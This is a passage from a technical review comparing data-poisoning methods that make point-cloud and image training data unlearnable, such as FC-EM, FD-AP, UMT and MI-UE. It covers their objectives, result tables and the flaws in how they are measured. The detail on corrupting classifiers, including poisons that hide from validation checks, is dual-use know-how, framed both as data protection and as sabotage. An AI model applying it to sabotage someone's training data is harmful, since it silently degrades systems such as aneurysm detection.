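The poisoner can also make classes overlap by raising the collision loss. In the earlier worked example, the loss rises from 0.41 to 5.3 if the similarity to the classmate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the other two similarities rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on point clouds in an appendix to the FC-EM paper. They call the method feature disentanglement, or FD-AP, although it mixes the classes. With a surrogate $\theta^*$ trained on clean data and then frozen, it solves

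$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta),y\big)+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fc}}(x+\delta,y)-\beta\,D_c(x+\delta,x)\Big].$$

This is AP with a distance penalty and one extra term, the collision loss weighted by $\zeta$. The method keeps the classification loss because AP depends on wrong-class features, such as features in a chair image that the surrogate classifies as a table, and only the classification loss uses the surrogate's classes. The collision loss depends only on whether two labels match, so raising it scatters the chairs and moves them towards other objects without referring to any particular class.

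A targeted version replaces each label $y$ with a chosen wrong label $\tau(y)$ and minimises both losses. The table shows the results for PointNet on ModelNet40, where the clean accuracy is 90.70%.

| Method | Clean test accuracy (%) | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| AP with penalty | 75.32 | 5.5 |
| FD-AP | 61.71 | 11.8 |
| Targeted AP with penalty | 72.61 | 5.1 |
| Targeted FD-AP | 52.88 | 7.0 |
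| FC-EM | 27.67 | 8.4 |

The collision term lowers accuracy by 14 points in the first version and by 20 in the targeted one. But the first version's perturbations are more than twice as large as AP's with the same penalty, so their size may explain some of the 14-point drop. They also exceed $10\times10^{-4}$, the distance above which Zhu and colleagues find clouds severely deformed.

The better result, 52.88%, probably comes from clustering rather than overlap. Suppose $\tau$ sends every class to a different one, for example chairs to tables and tables to lamps. Renaming the classes leaves the collision loss unchanged, so the targeted formula, which minimises this loss, clusters the classes just as FC-EM does. The only evidence for the reversed geometry is then the untargeted result, which is weaker and needs more distortion.

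Zhu and colleagues suggest that FD-AP performs worse than FC-EM because losses based on feature similarity need long optimisation. Contrastive learning often runs for 1,000 epochs, whereas FD-AP computes its perturbations once, on a frozen surrogate. They did not test this explanation by running FD-AP for longer. FD-AP may also perform worse because its surrogate never trains on the perturbed data.

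### Raising the Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

If 70% of the examples with some input $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, the best guess, "cat", is wrong 30% of the time. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) perturbs training data to raise this error, mostly by moving examples towards other classes.

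The true probabilities are unknown, so they estimate them from neighbouring examples:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=c}K(z_j,z_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}K(z_j,z_i)},\qquad K(u,v)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each neighbour votes for its own class, and closer neighbours count for more. For photographs, $z$ is the feature vector from a ResNet-18. Projected gradient ascent then adjusts all the perturbations within 8/255 to raise the average of $1-\max_c\hat p(c\mid x_i)$.

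For feature vectors of length 1, the estimated probability of an example's own class is the same share that appears inside the collision loss, with temperature $t=\sigma^2$ and without the self-term. This is because the squared distance $\|u-v\|_2^2$ equals $2-2s(u,v)$, so the weight $K$ is a constant times $\exp(s(u,v)/\sigma^2)$, and the constant cancels in the fraction. FC-EM and MI-UE raise this share, and FD-AP lowers it.

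The Bayes-error method leaves examples between classes, whereas FD-AP's collision term would reward moving them entirely into another class. In the worked example, if the two outsiders belong to different classes, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the estimated error is 0.33. The error is highest, at 0.67, when all three shares are equal. If the example moves entirely into one other class, that class's share approaches 1 and the estimated error returns to zero. On a two-dimensional toy dataset of interlocking half circles, the method did not always use the whole budget, presumably because moving further would have made some points less ambiguous.

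On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and ResNet-18 accuracy fell from 95.04% to 28.12%. Four other architectures reached between 18% and 31%. Unlike EntF, the method therefore works under ordinary training. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.5%, close to the 75.72% for EntF in the other paper's tests. Zhang and colleagues compare the 74.5% with ordinary training on clean data and report a drop of 21.5%. About half of that drop probably comes from adversarial training itself, which reached only 85.10% on clean data in the other paper's tests.

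The most distinctive result is for victims who also have clean data. A network trained on an unperturbed half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with EM noise raised this to 92.51%, but adding it with the Bayes-error perturbations lowered it to 69.68%. EM was stronger when all the training data was poisoned, reducing accuracy to 20.50%. A shortcut does little harm once half the examples lack it, but ambiguous examples can still blur the class boundary that clean examples help establish. The mixed version of the optimisation includes the clean examples with their perturbations fixed at zero, so it assumes that the poisoner knows the clean data. A data owner usually will not know it when the scraper adds pictures from elsewhere.

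### What the guarantee covers

The word "provably" in the title refers to a theorem that the optimisation never lowers the estimated Bayes error. This guarantee is modest, since an optimiser that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The proof is also incomplete, because it requires the gradient to change gradually but shows only that the gradient is bounded. The gradient of the maximum over classes changes abruptly wherever two classes tie. The optimisation moves towards these ties, and a fixed step can overshoot one and lower the estimate.

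It is also doubtful that the true Bayes error rises much. A person can still label the perturbed photographs correctly, so some classifier with a low error exists. The perturbations raise the estimated error of classifiers that use only one ResNet-18's features, but a victim that trains its own extractor does not have to use those features.

The accuracy figures also support this. An irreducible error of 0.2453 would still allow an accuracy of 75%, but the victims reached only 28% on clean test images, so most of the damage must have another source. If the ResNet-18 was an ordinary network, the perturbations probably contain fragile patterns of wrong classes, as AP's do. This would also explain why the method harms ordinary victims much more than EntF does.

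### Victims with a fixed feature extractor

Overlap should do the most harm when the victim cannot learn new features, as in transfer learning with a frozen extractor. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attacks such victims by adding poisoned images to a clean training set. The original data stay unchanged, so this setting fits a saboteur better than a data owner. The attacker knows the extractor and the training data.

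Their attack has three stages. The attacker first alters the weights of a trained linear layer until it classifies badly, which gives harmful weights $\hat w$. Next, they look for a set of feature vectors $\zeta$ that would keep a victim at those weights. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the poison's gradient must cancel that of the clean data:

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\big(g(\text{clean data});\hat w\big)+\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(\zeta;\hat w)=0.$$

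Finally, the attacker looks for images that have these features. For each harmful vector $\zeta_j$ they choose the clean image $b_j$ with the closest features, keep its label, and minimise

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x)-\zeta_j\|_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-b_j\|_2^2.$$

Lu and colleagues call this feature matching. It is the 2018 collision objective with a computed vector in place of a test image's features, and they solve it with the same two alternating steps.

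The table shows clean test accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after the attacker adds 1,500 poisons to the 50,000 training images. One extractor was a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels, and the other was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.71 | 93.03 |
| Harmful features inserted directly | 53.10 | 50.01 |
| Gradient cancelling on pixels, no limit | 60.17 | 53.68 |
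| Gradient cancelling on pixels, limited | 87.21 | 88.63 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 83.41 | 71.50 |

The harmful features do great damage, but in practice an attacker can submit only images. Without a limit on pixel values, the attack produces noise with values about 100 times the normal range, which a basic check would catch. Feature matching does better than the attack with limited pixel values, but it achieves only about a sixth of the possible damage on the CIFAR-10 extractor. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces accuracy there to 77.24%, but a person can easily spot the resulting images.

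The 71.50% on the ImageNet extractor is misleading. About 12% of those poisons had abnormally large pixel values, and when Lu and colleagues removed them, accuracy returned to 85.82%.

They find this difficulty surprising, because adversarial examples show that tiny pixel changes can alter features drastically. But an adversarial example only has to move the features far enough in some useful direction, whereas feature matching has to reproduce all 512 coordinates of a particular vector, or 2,048 with the larger extractor. The 2018 attack had an easier goal in one respect, since its target vector came from a real photograph. There may be no image that produces a vector chosen to cancel a gradient, let alone one that resembles a clean photograph.

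Relabelling may also cause some of the loss. The second stage computes each harmful vector for a particular label, but the third gives it the label of the closest clean image. If the two labels differ, the gradient changes and may no longer cancel that of the clean data, even if the features match perfectly. Inserting the harmful features directly under their new labels would show how much damage is lost through relabelling.

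Perturbing every training image doesn't overcome a frozen extractor either, at least with EM. When Lu and colleagues used the frozen extractors to compute EM noise for the whole training set, accuracy fell only to 82.16% on the CIFAR-10 extractor and 85.15% on the ImageNet one. They did not try EntF, which pushes and pulls features without needing an exact match. A victim with a frozen extractor would be unable to separate those features again.

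## Measuring the loss of accuracy at a fixed budget

Comparing clustering with overlap, or either of them with EM and AP, requires a common measure of damage. The usual one is the fall in clean test accuracy. A researcher trains one network on the clean data and an identical one on the poisoned data, then tests both on the same unperturbed examples:

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon).$$

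The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is part of the measure, because almost any method looks strong if it may change the examples enough.

With $K$ equally common classes, guessing gives an accuracy of $1/K$. Accuracy can fall below this level if a network confuses classes systematically, but the poisoner gains nothing from that. A network that called every frog a truck and every truck a frog would score zero on both classes, yet swapping the two names would make it perfect. Chance level is therefore the practical floor, and it helps to state the damage as a share of the accuracy that was there to lose:

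$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{A_{\text{clean}} - 1/K}.$$

### FC-EM on objects, scans and faces

Zhu and colleagues tested FC-EM on several kinds of point cloud. ScanObjectNN contains scans of real objects in 15 classes, with 2,309 for training and 581 for testing. The researchers generated the face data, 5,000 artificial scans of 100 faces, from a statistical model of face shape. In the table, the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim, and the share lost is calculated as if all classes were equally common.

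| Dataset | Victim | Clean (%) | FC-EM (%) | Points lost | Share lost | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 90.70 | 27.67 | 63.03 | 71% | 8.4 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 93.06 | 31.12 | 61.94 | 68% | 8.9 |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.64 | 32.46 | 60.18 | 67% | 8.1 |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 92.02 | 34.32 | 57.70 | 64% | 5.5 |
| ModelNet40 | PointMLP | 93.84 | 21.88 | 71.96 | 79% | 6.4 |
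| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 74.87 | 33.21 | 41.66 | 61% | 4.6 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 85.54 | 27.71 | 57.83 | 73% | 8.7 |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 81.07 | 23.41 | 57.66 | 77% | 4.5 |
| Faces | PointNet | 98.1 | 11.0 | 87.1 | 90% | 8.5 |

The two measures of damage can rank results differently. DGCNN loses fewer points on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40 but a larger share of its usable accuracy, because its accuracy on ScanObjectNN starts lower. On ModelNet40, networks poisoned with FC-EM still classify between a fifth and a third of the test objects correctly, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 classes.

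ScanObjectNN also seems easier to poison with other methods. Targeted AP lowers DGCNN's accuracy on it to 26.68%, only about three points above the accuracy under FC-EM, though with nearly three times the Chamfer distance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanned objects are harder to learn, so even weak poisons work well on them.

### An F1-score of zero

For medical data the paper uses a different measure. IntrA is a collection of blood-vessel segments from the brain, and the network has to decide whether each one contains an aneurysm. The F1-score is

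$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the aneurysms found, $FP$ the healthy segments mistaken for aneurysms and $FN$ the aneurysms missed. FC-EM lowers it from 0.667 to 0.285 with PointNet, and to exactly zero with PointNet++ (from 0.821) and DGCNN (from 0.741).

An F1-score of zero here means that the network labels every segment "healthy", so $TP$ is zero. Its accuracy can still be high. If 80 of the 406 test segments were aneurysms, this network would be right 80% of the time. Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50% but an F1-score of about 0.28, and labeling every segment "aneurysm" would give an F1-score of 0.33.

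The zero is therefore not comparable with zero accuracy, or even with chance accuracy. The failure is still dangerous, because a hospital that checked only overall accuracy might not notice that the model misses every aneurysm.

### Transfer between networks

A data owner cannot know which network a scraper will use. The table shows clean test accuracy on ModelNet40, in percent, for each combination of surrogate and victim.

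| Victim | Surrogate: PointNet | Surrogate: PointNet++ | Surrogate: DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 27.67 | 38.01 | 30.83 |
| PointNet++ | 35.05 | 31.12 | 33.95 |
| DGCNN | 33.31 | 37.88 | 32.50 |

Each poison works best, or nearly best, on the architecture used to generate it. If the attacker guesses the victim's architecture wrong, the poison removes at most about ten fewer points of accuracy, out of the sixty or so that FC-EM removes. Perturbations from PointNet++ transfer worst, while those from DGCNN do slightly more harm to PointNet than to DGCNN. The three networks process points quite differently, so the transfer suggests that FC-EM's patterns are not specific to one surrogate.

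### Unequal budgets in the main comparison

FC-EM gives the lowest accuracy in the paper's main comparison on ModelNet40, but the methods there did not have the same budget. EM, AP and targeted AP had a hard limit of 0.08 per coordinate and no distance penalty. Their penalised versions and FC-EM had a Chamfer penalty with β = 1 and no hard limit. On PointNet, the average Chamfer distance was 29.7 × 10⁻⁴ for EM, 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ for FC-EM and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for penalised EM. FC-EM therefore lowered accuracy more than EM with much less distortion, but it needed about five times as much distortion as penalised EM to outperform it.

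Two methods with the same β can end up using very different distance budgets, because β sets how much the loss must fall to offset a given increase in distance. Suppose moving a few points adds 0.001 to the penalty. The optimiser rejects the move if it lowers cross-entropy by 0.0005, but accepts it if the loss is instead the collision loss and the move lowers that by 0.01.

Zhu and colleagues also ran FC-EM with other values of β, which allows a fairer comparison. At β = 20, its Chamfer distance on PointNet is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, close to that of penalised EM. FC-EM then lowers accuracy by about 31 points, to 59.28%, while penalised EM lowers it by about 4.5 points, to 86.22%. At β = 3, FC-EM's distance is close to that of the penalised AP methods. The table extends the comparison to other data. It compares FC-EM with the strongest rival, out of six, whose Chamfer distance is at most a third larger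 than FC-EM's. Distances in the table are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Dataset and victim | FC-EM (%) | Distance | Strongest rival (%) | Distance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet, β = 20 | 59.28 | 2.0 | Penalised EM, 86.22 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet, β = 3 | 41.45 | 4.9 | Penalised targeted AP, 72.61 | 5.1 | 31.2 |
| ScanObjectNN, PointNet | 33.21 | 4.6 | Penalised targeted AP, 50.60 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
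| ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ | 27.71 | 8.7 | Targeted AP, 34.77 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| ScanObjectNN, DGCNN | 23.41 | 4.5 | Penalised targeted AP, 43.72 | 5.9 | 20.3 |
| Faces, PointNet | 11.0 | 8.5 | Targeted AP, 46.9 | 7.3 | 35.9 |

FC-EM still leads in every row, though on ScanObjectNN its margin is sometimes much smaller than the main comparison with penalised EM would suggest. The closest competitor is nearly always a version of targeted AP. Sweeping β for that method would make the comparison even cleaner, since its distances happen to be close to FC-EM's in only some of the experiments.

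Distances from different datasets are harder to compare. On OmniObject3D, another collection of scanned objects, FC-EM lowers PointNet's accuracy from 72.6% to 20.1%, while penalised AP lowers it to 50.2% at a similar distance. The distances are around 10⁻⁶ for all methods, roughly a thousand times smaller than on ModelNet40. This may be because the OmniObject3D clouds are on a smaller scale. The Chamfer distance grows with the square of a cloud's size, so shrinking every cloud tenfold would divide it by 100. A budget in Chamfer distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the clouds have a standard size.

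### The same comparison under a hard limit

Zhu and colleagues also ran FC-EM with the hard limit of 0.08 per coordinate that they had used for EM and AP. This second fixed-budget comparison, with PointNet on ModelNet40, gave a different result.

| Method, limit of 0.08 per coordinate | Clean test accuracy (%) | Points lost | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 82.98 | 7.72 | 29.7 |
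| AP | 69.37 | 21.33 | 27.3 |
| Targeted AP | 61.95 | 28.75 | 26.7 |
| FC-EM | 59.52 | 31.18 | 42.0 |

FC-EM is still far ahead of EM, but it leads targeted AP by only 2.4 points, or about 60 of the 2,468 test objects. Another training run could easily change a gap of that size. FC-EM also distorts the clouds more than targeted AP within the same limit. The collision loss thus has a large advantage when the budget limits Chamfer distance, but almost none over the best rival when it limits coordinates.

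FC-EM removes only half as much accuracy with the hard limit as with the penalty at β = 1, even though the Chamfer distance is five times as large with the hard limit. This is probably because the penalty allows movements that the hard limit forbids. Sliding a point along an object's surface hardly changes the Chamfer distance but can change the point's coordinates by much more than 0.08.

The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, gives some support for this. The printed values appear to be squared, since a point that moves by 0.08 in all three coordinates travels $0.08\sqrt{3}\approx0.139$, whose square, 0.0192, is close to the 0.0187 printed for FC-EM under the hard limit. If so, the worst point in the penalised clouds lies about 0.116 from its nearest neighbour, nearly as far as the hard limit would allow, although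 the average point is much closer. A point that has slid along the surface must have travelled farther than its nearest-neighbour distance.

Zhu and colleagues also mention that FC-EM's clouds are visibly uneven, with points bunched in some places and sparse in others. Sliding would produce this pattern, and the Chamfer distance is not very sensitive to it. Publishing the largest coordinate change in the penalised clouds would settle the question.

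### The trade-off curve

The runs with different values of β, all using PointNet on ModelNet40, show how much accuracy FC-EM removes for a given distortion.

| β | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻⁴) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 59.28 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 56.52 | 34.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 46.43 | 44.3 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 41.45 | 49.3 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 32.21 | 58.5 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 28.32 | 62.4 |
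| 1 | 8.4 | 27.67 | 63.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.2 | 27.19 | 63.5 |
| 0.6 | 12.7 | 28.65 | 62.1 |
| 0.4 | 19.7 | 25.36 | 65.3 |
| 0.2 | 37.8 | 22.12 | 68.6 |

The loss of accuracy rises steeply with distance and then flattens. Between distances of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, accuracy falls by nearly six points for each additional 10⁻⁴. Between 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 37.8 × 10⁻⁴, it falls by only about 0.2 points per 10⁻⁴. The default of β = 1 lies just past the point where the curve flattens, and β = 1.5 would do almost the same damage with 12% less distortion. Point clouds deform severely above 10 × 10⁻⁴, so the flat part of the curve is of little use to an attacker who wants the perturbation to go unnoticed. At β = 0.1, the lowest value in the sweep, the clouds are visibly deformed, but PointNet's accuracy is still 19.73%, which is not close to chance.

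The curve also gives the Chamfer distance at which an attack removes half of the classifier's usable accuracy, which does not depend on the choice of β. PointNet has about 88 points of usable accuracy on ModelNet40, and FC-EM removes half of them at a distance of roughly 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. Researchers could use this measure to compare methods even when their penalties work differently.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the noise. Accuracy is 1.5 points higher at β = 0.6 than at β = 0.8, although the distortion is larger. Variation between runs is the only obvious explanation, so gaps of a point or two between methods are weak evidence that one method is better.

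### Poisoning by rotation and scaling

*Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an alternative to FC-EM that moves points much farther. The method, UMT (class-wise multi-transformation), transforms all the objects of a class in the same way and needs no surrogate or gradient. In its standard form, it rotates each class by its own set of angles and shrinks it by its own factor, between 0.6 and 0.8. For 40 classes, the poisoner draws four random angles for each of the three axes, which gives 64 combinations, and assigns one to each class. The angles are at most 15 degrees around two of the axes and at most 120 degrees around the third.

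The victim model learns to predict the class from the transformation. Wang and colleagues showed this with rotation alone on ModelNet10, a ten-class version of ModelNet40. A PointNet trained on objects that had been given one rotation per class classified 29.85% of clean test objects correctly. It classified 99.67% correctly when the test objects had their own class's rotation, and 10.68% when they had another class's rotation. Rotating each training object by its own random angles did not lower accuracy (91.52%, against 89.32% for clean training), because random rotations carry no information about the class.

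The main results compare UMT only with clean training, so comparing it with FC-EM requires combining figures from two papers. The table shows these figures for the networks that both teams tested.

| Dataset | Victim | FC-EM: clean → poisoned (%) | UMT: clean → poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 90.70 → 27.67 | 86.18 → 8.30 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 93.06 → 31.12 | 90.55 → 18.71 |
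| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 92.64 → 32.46 | 89.51 → 11.60 |
| ModelNet40 | PointMLP | 93.84 → 21.88 | 87.31 → 10.90 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 74.87 → 33.21 | 65.20 → 14.55 |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet++ | 85.54 → 27.71 | 77.38 → 49.41 |
| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 81.07 → 23.41 | 72.66 → 20.96 |

UMT lowers accuracy more than FC-EM on ModelNet40. The results on ScanObjectNN are mixed, and with PointNet++, FC-EM lowers accuracy by about twice as many percentage points as UMT. The clean accuracies differ by up to ten percentage points between the papers, which shows that the two teams trained their victim models differently.

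The budgets are not comparable, because the Chamfer distance greatly overstates how suspicious a rotation or a change of size looks in a single object. If a hollow sphere of radius 1 shrinks to a radius of 0.7, every point is 0.3 from the nearest point of the original, and the Chamfer distance is $2\times0.3^2=0.18$, more than 200 times FC-EM's average on ModelNet40. Yet the result is still a normal sphere, and a rotated chair still looks like a chair. However, someone who sorted the dataset by class might notice that all the chairs lean the same way.

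UMT therefore shows that a poisoner doesn't need a deep feature loss for point clouds if whole-object transformations are acceptable, but it leaves open whether anything simpler than FC-EM works within a small Chamfer distance.

Wang and colleagues also criticise FC-EM for ignoring authorised users, who need to train on the data. This matters when the aim is to protect data, but not when it is sabotage. A data owner using UMT can send authorised users a few numbers per class that let them undo the transformations and train almost as well as on clean data. An owner using FC-EM would have to send them the originals or a separate perturbation for each object.

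### PointAPA and networks that ignore rotation

PointAPA, another method from 2024 by some of the same researchers, poisons point clouds by rotation alone. Wang and colleagues write that rotation-invariant networks easily defeat it. Such networks compute the same features however an object is turned, so they cannot use the rotation to predict the class.

The evidence comes from a rotation-only version of UMT, which stands in for PointAPA. RIConv, a rotation-invariant network, reached 88.25% on ModelNet40 after training on rotated classes, so the poison failed completely. But LGR-Net, which the paper also describes as rotation-invariant, reached only 40.24%, so it is doubtful that all such networks resist the poison.

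Scaling has the same weakness. 3DGCN, a network that ignores size, reached 88.72% accuracy on data poisoned by scaling alone. Combining the two transformations lowered RIConv's accuracy to 24.39% and 3DGCN's to 26.58%, which is why UMT uses both. However, the combination did not lower RIConv++'s accuracy on KITTI, a set of road-traffic scans. RIConv++ reached 99.80% on UMT's data, compared with 99.64% on clean data, and adding twisting and shearing made almost no difference.

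### MI-UE at 8/255

Image methods have a standard budget of 8/255, so comparisons between them look simpler. At this budget, MI-UE lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, from 76.65% to 1.17% on CIFAR-100, and from about 80% to 1.03% on ImageNet-subset. Random guessing would give 10%, 1% and 1%. The table compares MI-UE with other methods on the two 100-class datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-subset (%) |
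|---|---|---|
| EM | 2.09 | 1.26 |
| NTGA | 3.08 | 8.42 |
| REM | 7.52 | 13.74 |
| SEM | 6.29 | 4.10 |
| TUE | 1.34 | 4.95 |
| MI-UE | 1.17 | 1.03 |

MI-UE is the strongest method on all three datasets, but the second strongest is AP on CIFAR-10, TUE on CIFAR-100 and EM on ImageNet-subset. Rankings from CIFAR-10 alone would be misleading, because EM is weak there, leaving 24.17% accuracy, but nearly perfect on ImageNet-subset.

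Zhu and colleagues computed all of MI-UE's perturbations with a ResNet-18 and tested how well they transferred to other victim models. The next table shows the clean test accuracy of each of these models under MI-UE and under the strongest competing method.

| Victim | CIFAR-10: MI-UE (%) | Strongest rival (%) | CIFAR-100: MI-UE (%) | Strongest rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.98 | TUE, 10.01 | 1.72 | EM, 2.14 |
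| DenseNet-121 | 9.93 | TUE, 11.41 | 1.11 | TUE, 2.10 |
| WRN34-10 | 10.68 | AP, 11.28 | 1.48 | EM, 2.45 |
| ViT-B | 15.51 | GUE, 17.72 | 2.62 | AP, 3.23 |

The first three victims are convolutional networks like the surrogate, and MI-UE reduces all of them to chance accuracy or very near it. ViT-B, a vision transformer that splits the image into square patches and relates them to one another, stays slightly more accurate. It scores 15.51% on CIFAR-10, which is 5.5 points above guessing, compared with 90.92% when trained on clean data, so MI-UE removes 93% of its accuracy above chance. Larger transformers score slightly lower, with ViT-Large at 14.43% and ViT-Huge at 13.78%.

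Other methods lose much more of their effectiveness when the classifier changes from ResNet-18 to ViT-B. Accuracy under TUE rises from 11.25% to 35.54%, and under AP from 11.21% to 24.21%. The spread among the three methods therefore grows from 1.3 points to 20.

### At the floor

If a poison brings accuracy to chance, a stronger one cannot lower it further. The budget sweep for MI-UE shows this problem.

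| Clean test accuracy (%) at a budget of | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.49 | 10.09 | 9.95 | 9.83 | 9.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

Quadrupling the budget has almost no effect on accuracy. The accuracy of random guessing on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so all five results are compatible with guessing. FC-EM's curve has a visible bend, but MI-UE's must bend below 4/255, where nobody measured it.

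The sweep does support one comparison, since MI-UE does more damage at 4/255 than any other method in the paper does at 8/255. With half their budget, it leads EM, NTGA and REM by more than 12 points, which is convincing. Its 0.7-point lead over AP is not convincing, because AP might also be close to chance at 4/255.

Variation between training runs makes small differences even less informative. The MI-UE paper reports the accuracy of a three-layer network trained on its poison as 14.16% in one table and 11.43% in another. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained each victim model three times on CIFAR-10 poisoned with each of 13 methods. For an undefended ResNet-18, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.4 points for the median method and 5.4 points for class-targeted AP.

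Differences between papers are larger still. The table collects results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations from the same two methods.

| Paper | EM (%) | Class-targeted AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2022 | 14.74 | – |
| Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024 | – | 9.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 24.17 | – |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | 26.52 | 29.85 |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 18.26 | 31.41 |

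Victim accuracy under class-targeted AP is either at chance or 20 points above it, depending on which team ran the test. Differences in how the victims were trained probably explain part of this gap. Zhu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.5, while Ye and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and Wang, Zhang and colleagues for 80, both with an initial rate of 0.1. A method's accuracy drop is meaningful only when compared with the drops from other methods that the same team tested in the same way.

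The measured loss also depends on when the researcher measures accuracy. With several image poisons, the victim's clean test accuracy rises in the first epochs and then falls, so its best value during training can be well above the final one. FC-EM appears not to have this weakness. On ModelNet40, training and validation accuracy approached 100% within the first few epochs, while clean test accuracy stayed low throughout. The validation objects were evidently poisoned too, so a victim who relied on them would see no sign of the poisoning.

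### Tests that still separate strong methods

The most direct remedy is to test smaller budgets. Pixel values are whole numbers, so only three budgets (1/255, 2/255 and 3/255) lie below 4/255, where MI-UE already reduces accuracy to the floor. Methods could then be ranked by the smallest budget that removes half the usable accuracy, much as they are ranked by half-damage distance for point clouds.

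Poisoning a single class of CIFAR-100 leaves 99% of the data clean, but most methods still sharply reduce accuracy on the poisoned class. Without poisoning, accuracy on that class is 88%. MI-UE lowers it to 1%, AP to 3%, EM to 8% and NTGA to 26%. GUE and AR have almost no effect, with accuracies of 86% and 90%, although AR lowers CIFAR-100 accuracy to 6.19% when it poisons the whole dataset. Each class has only 100 test images, so the single-class results for MI-UE and AP differ by two images.

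MI-UE is less effective on ImageNet-subset, where it lowers accuracy on the poisoned class from 92% to 16%. Accuracy on the other 99 classes also drops, from 80.31% to 72.61%. This side effect did not occur on the CIFAR datasets, and the paper does not explain it.

Poisoning methods differ much more in their effect when the victim uses defences. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, five methods reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 to between 9.4% and 13.3%. With the same five methods, accuracy averaged over seven defences ranged from 24.7% to 67.2%. Across all 13 methods, the rank correlation between undefended accuracy and this average is only about 0.2, so undefended accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a poison will work against a scraper who uses defences.

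The most robust method in those tests was the team's own, DUNE, but it did not have the same budget as the other methods. It first perturbs each image by up to 8/255, much as class-targeted AP does, and then shifts the red, green and blue values of the whole image by amounts that depend on the class, so the total change can exceed 8/255. Some of the other methods do not use a per-pixel limit, such as one that alters a single pixel and another that blurs each class with its own filter. The comparison does not include MI-UE.

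The methods rank differently again when the victim model is trained with a contrastive objective instead of for classification. MI-UE's loss is designed for supervised training, so Zhu and colleagues made a contrastive variant by adding the strong image alterations that AUE uses. This variant lowered SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.71% to 52.84%, compared with 56.32% for TUE and 89.54% for EM. All three methods left accuracy far above the 10% expected from random guessing.

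DUNE's effect on image search was also modest. The researchers trained a model to match photographs with captions and measured how often the correct match was among the first ten results. The rate fell from 22.7% to 13.9% when the model searched for captions, but only from 18.5% to 16.7% when it searched for photographs. UMT's effect on segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every point of a scanned room, varied widely by method. The share of points classified correctly fell from 74.76% to 15.89% for PointNet++, but only from 79.00% to 66.41% for SegNN, which needs no training.

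Ye and colleagues propose replacing test accuracy, which they argue depends on the task, with unlearnable distance, the number of parameters that remain sensitive during poisoned training divided by the number during clean training. This ratio has no floor at chance level, but it depends strongly on the network. In the published comparison of networks, some ratios for class-targeted AP and the one-pixel method appear to be wrong, because every count seems to be divided by the clean count for ResNet-18, 3.32, even when the victim is a different network. The clean count for a vision transformer is 1.15, and dividing by that instead raises its ratio from 0.584 to about 1.69 for AP and from 0.818 to about 2.36 for the one-pixel method.

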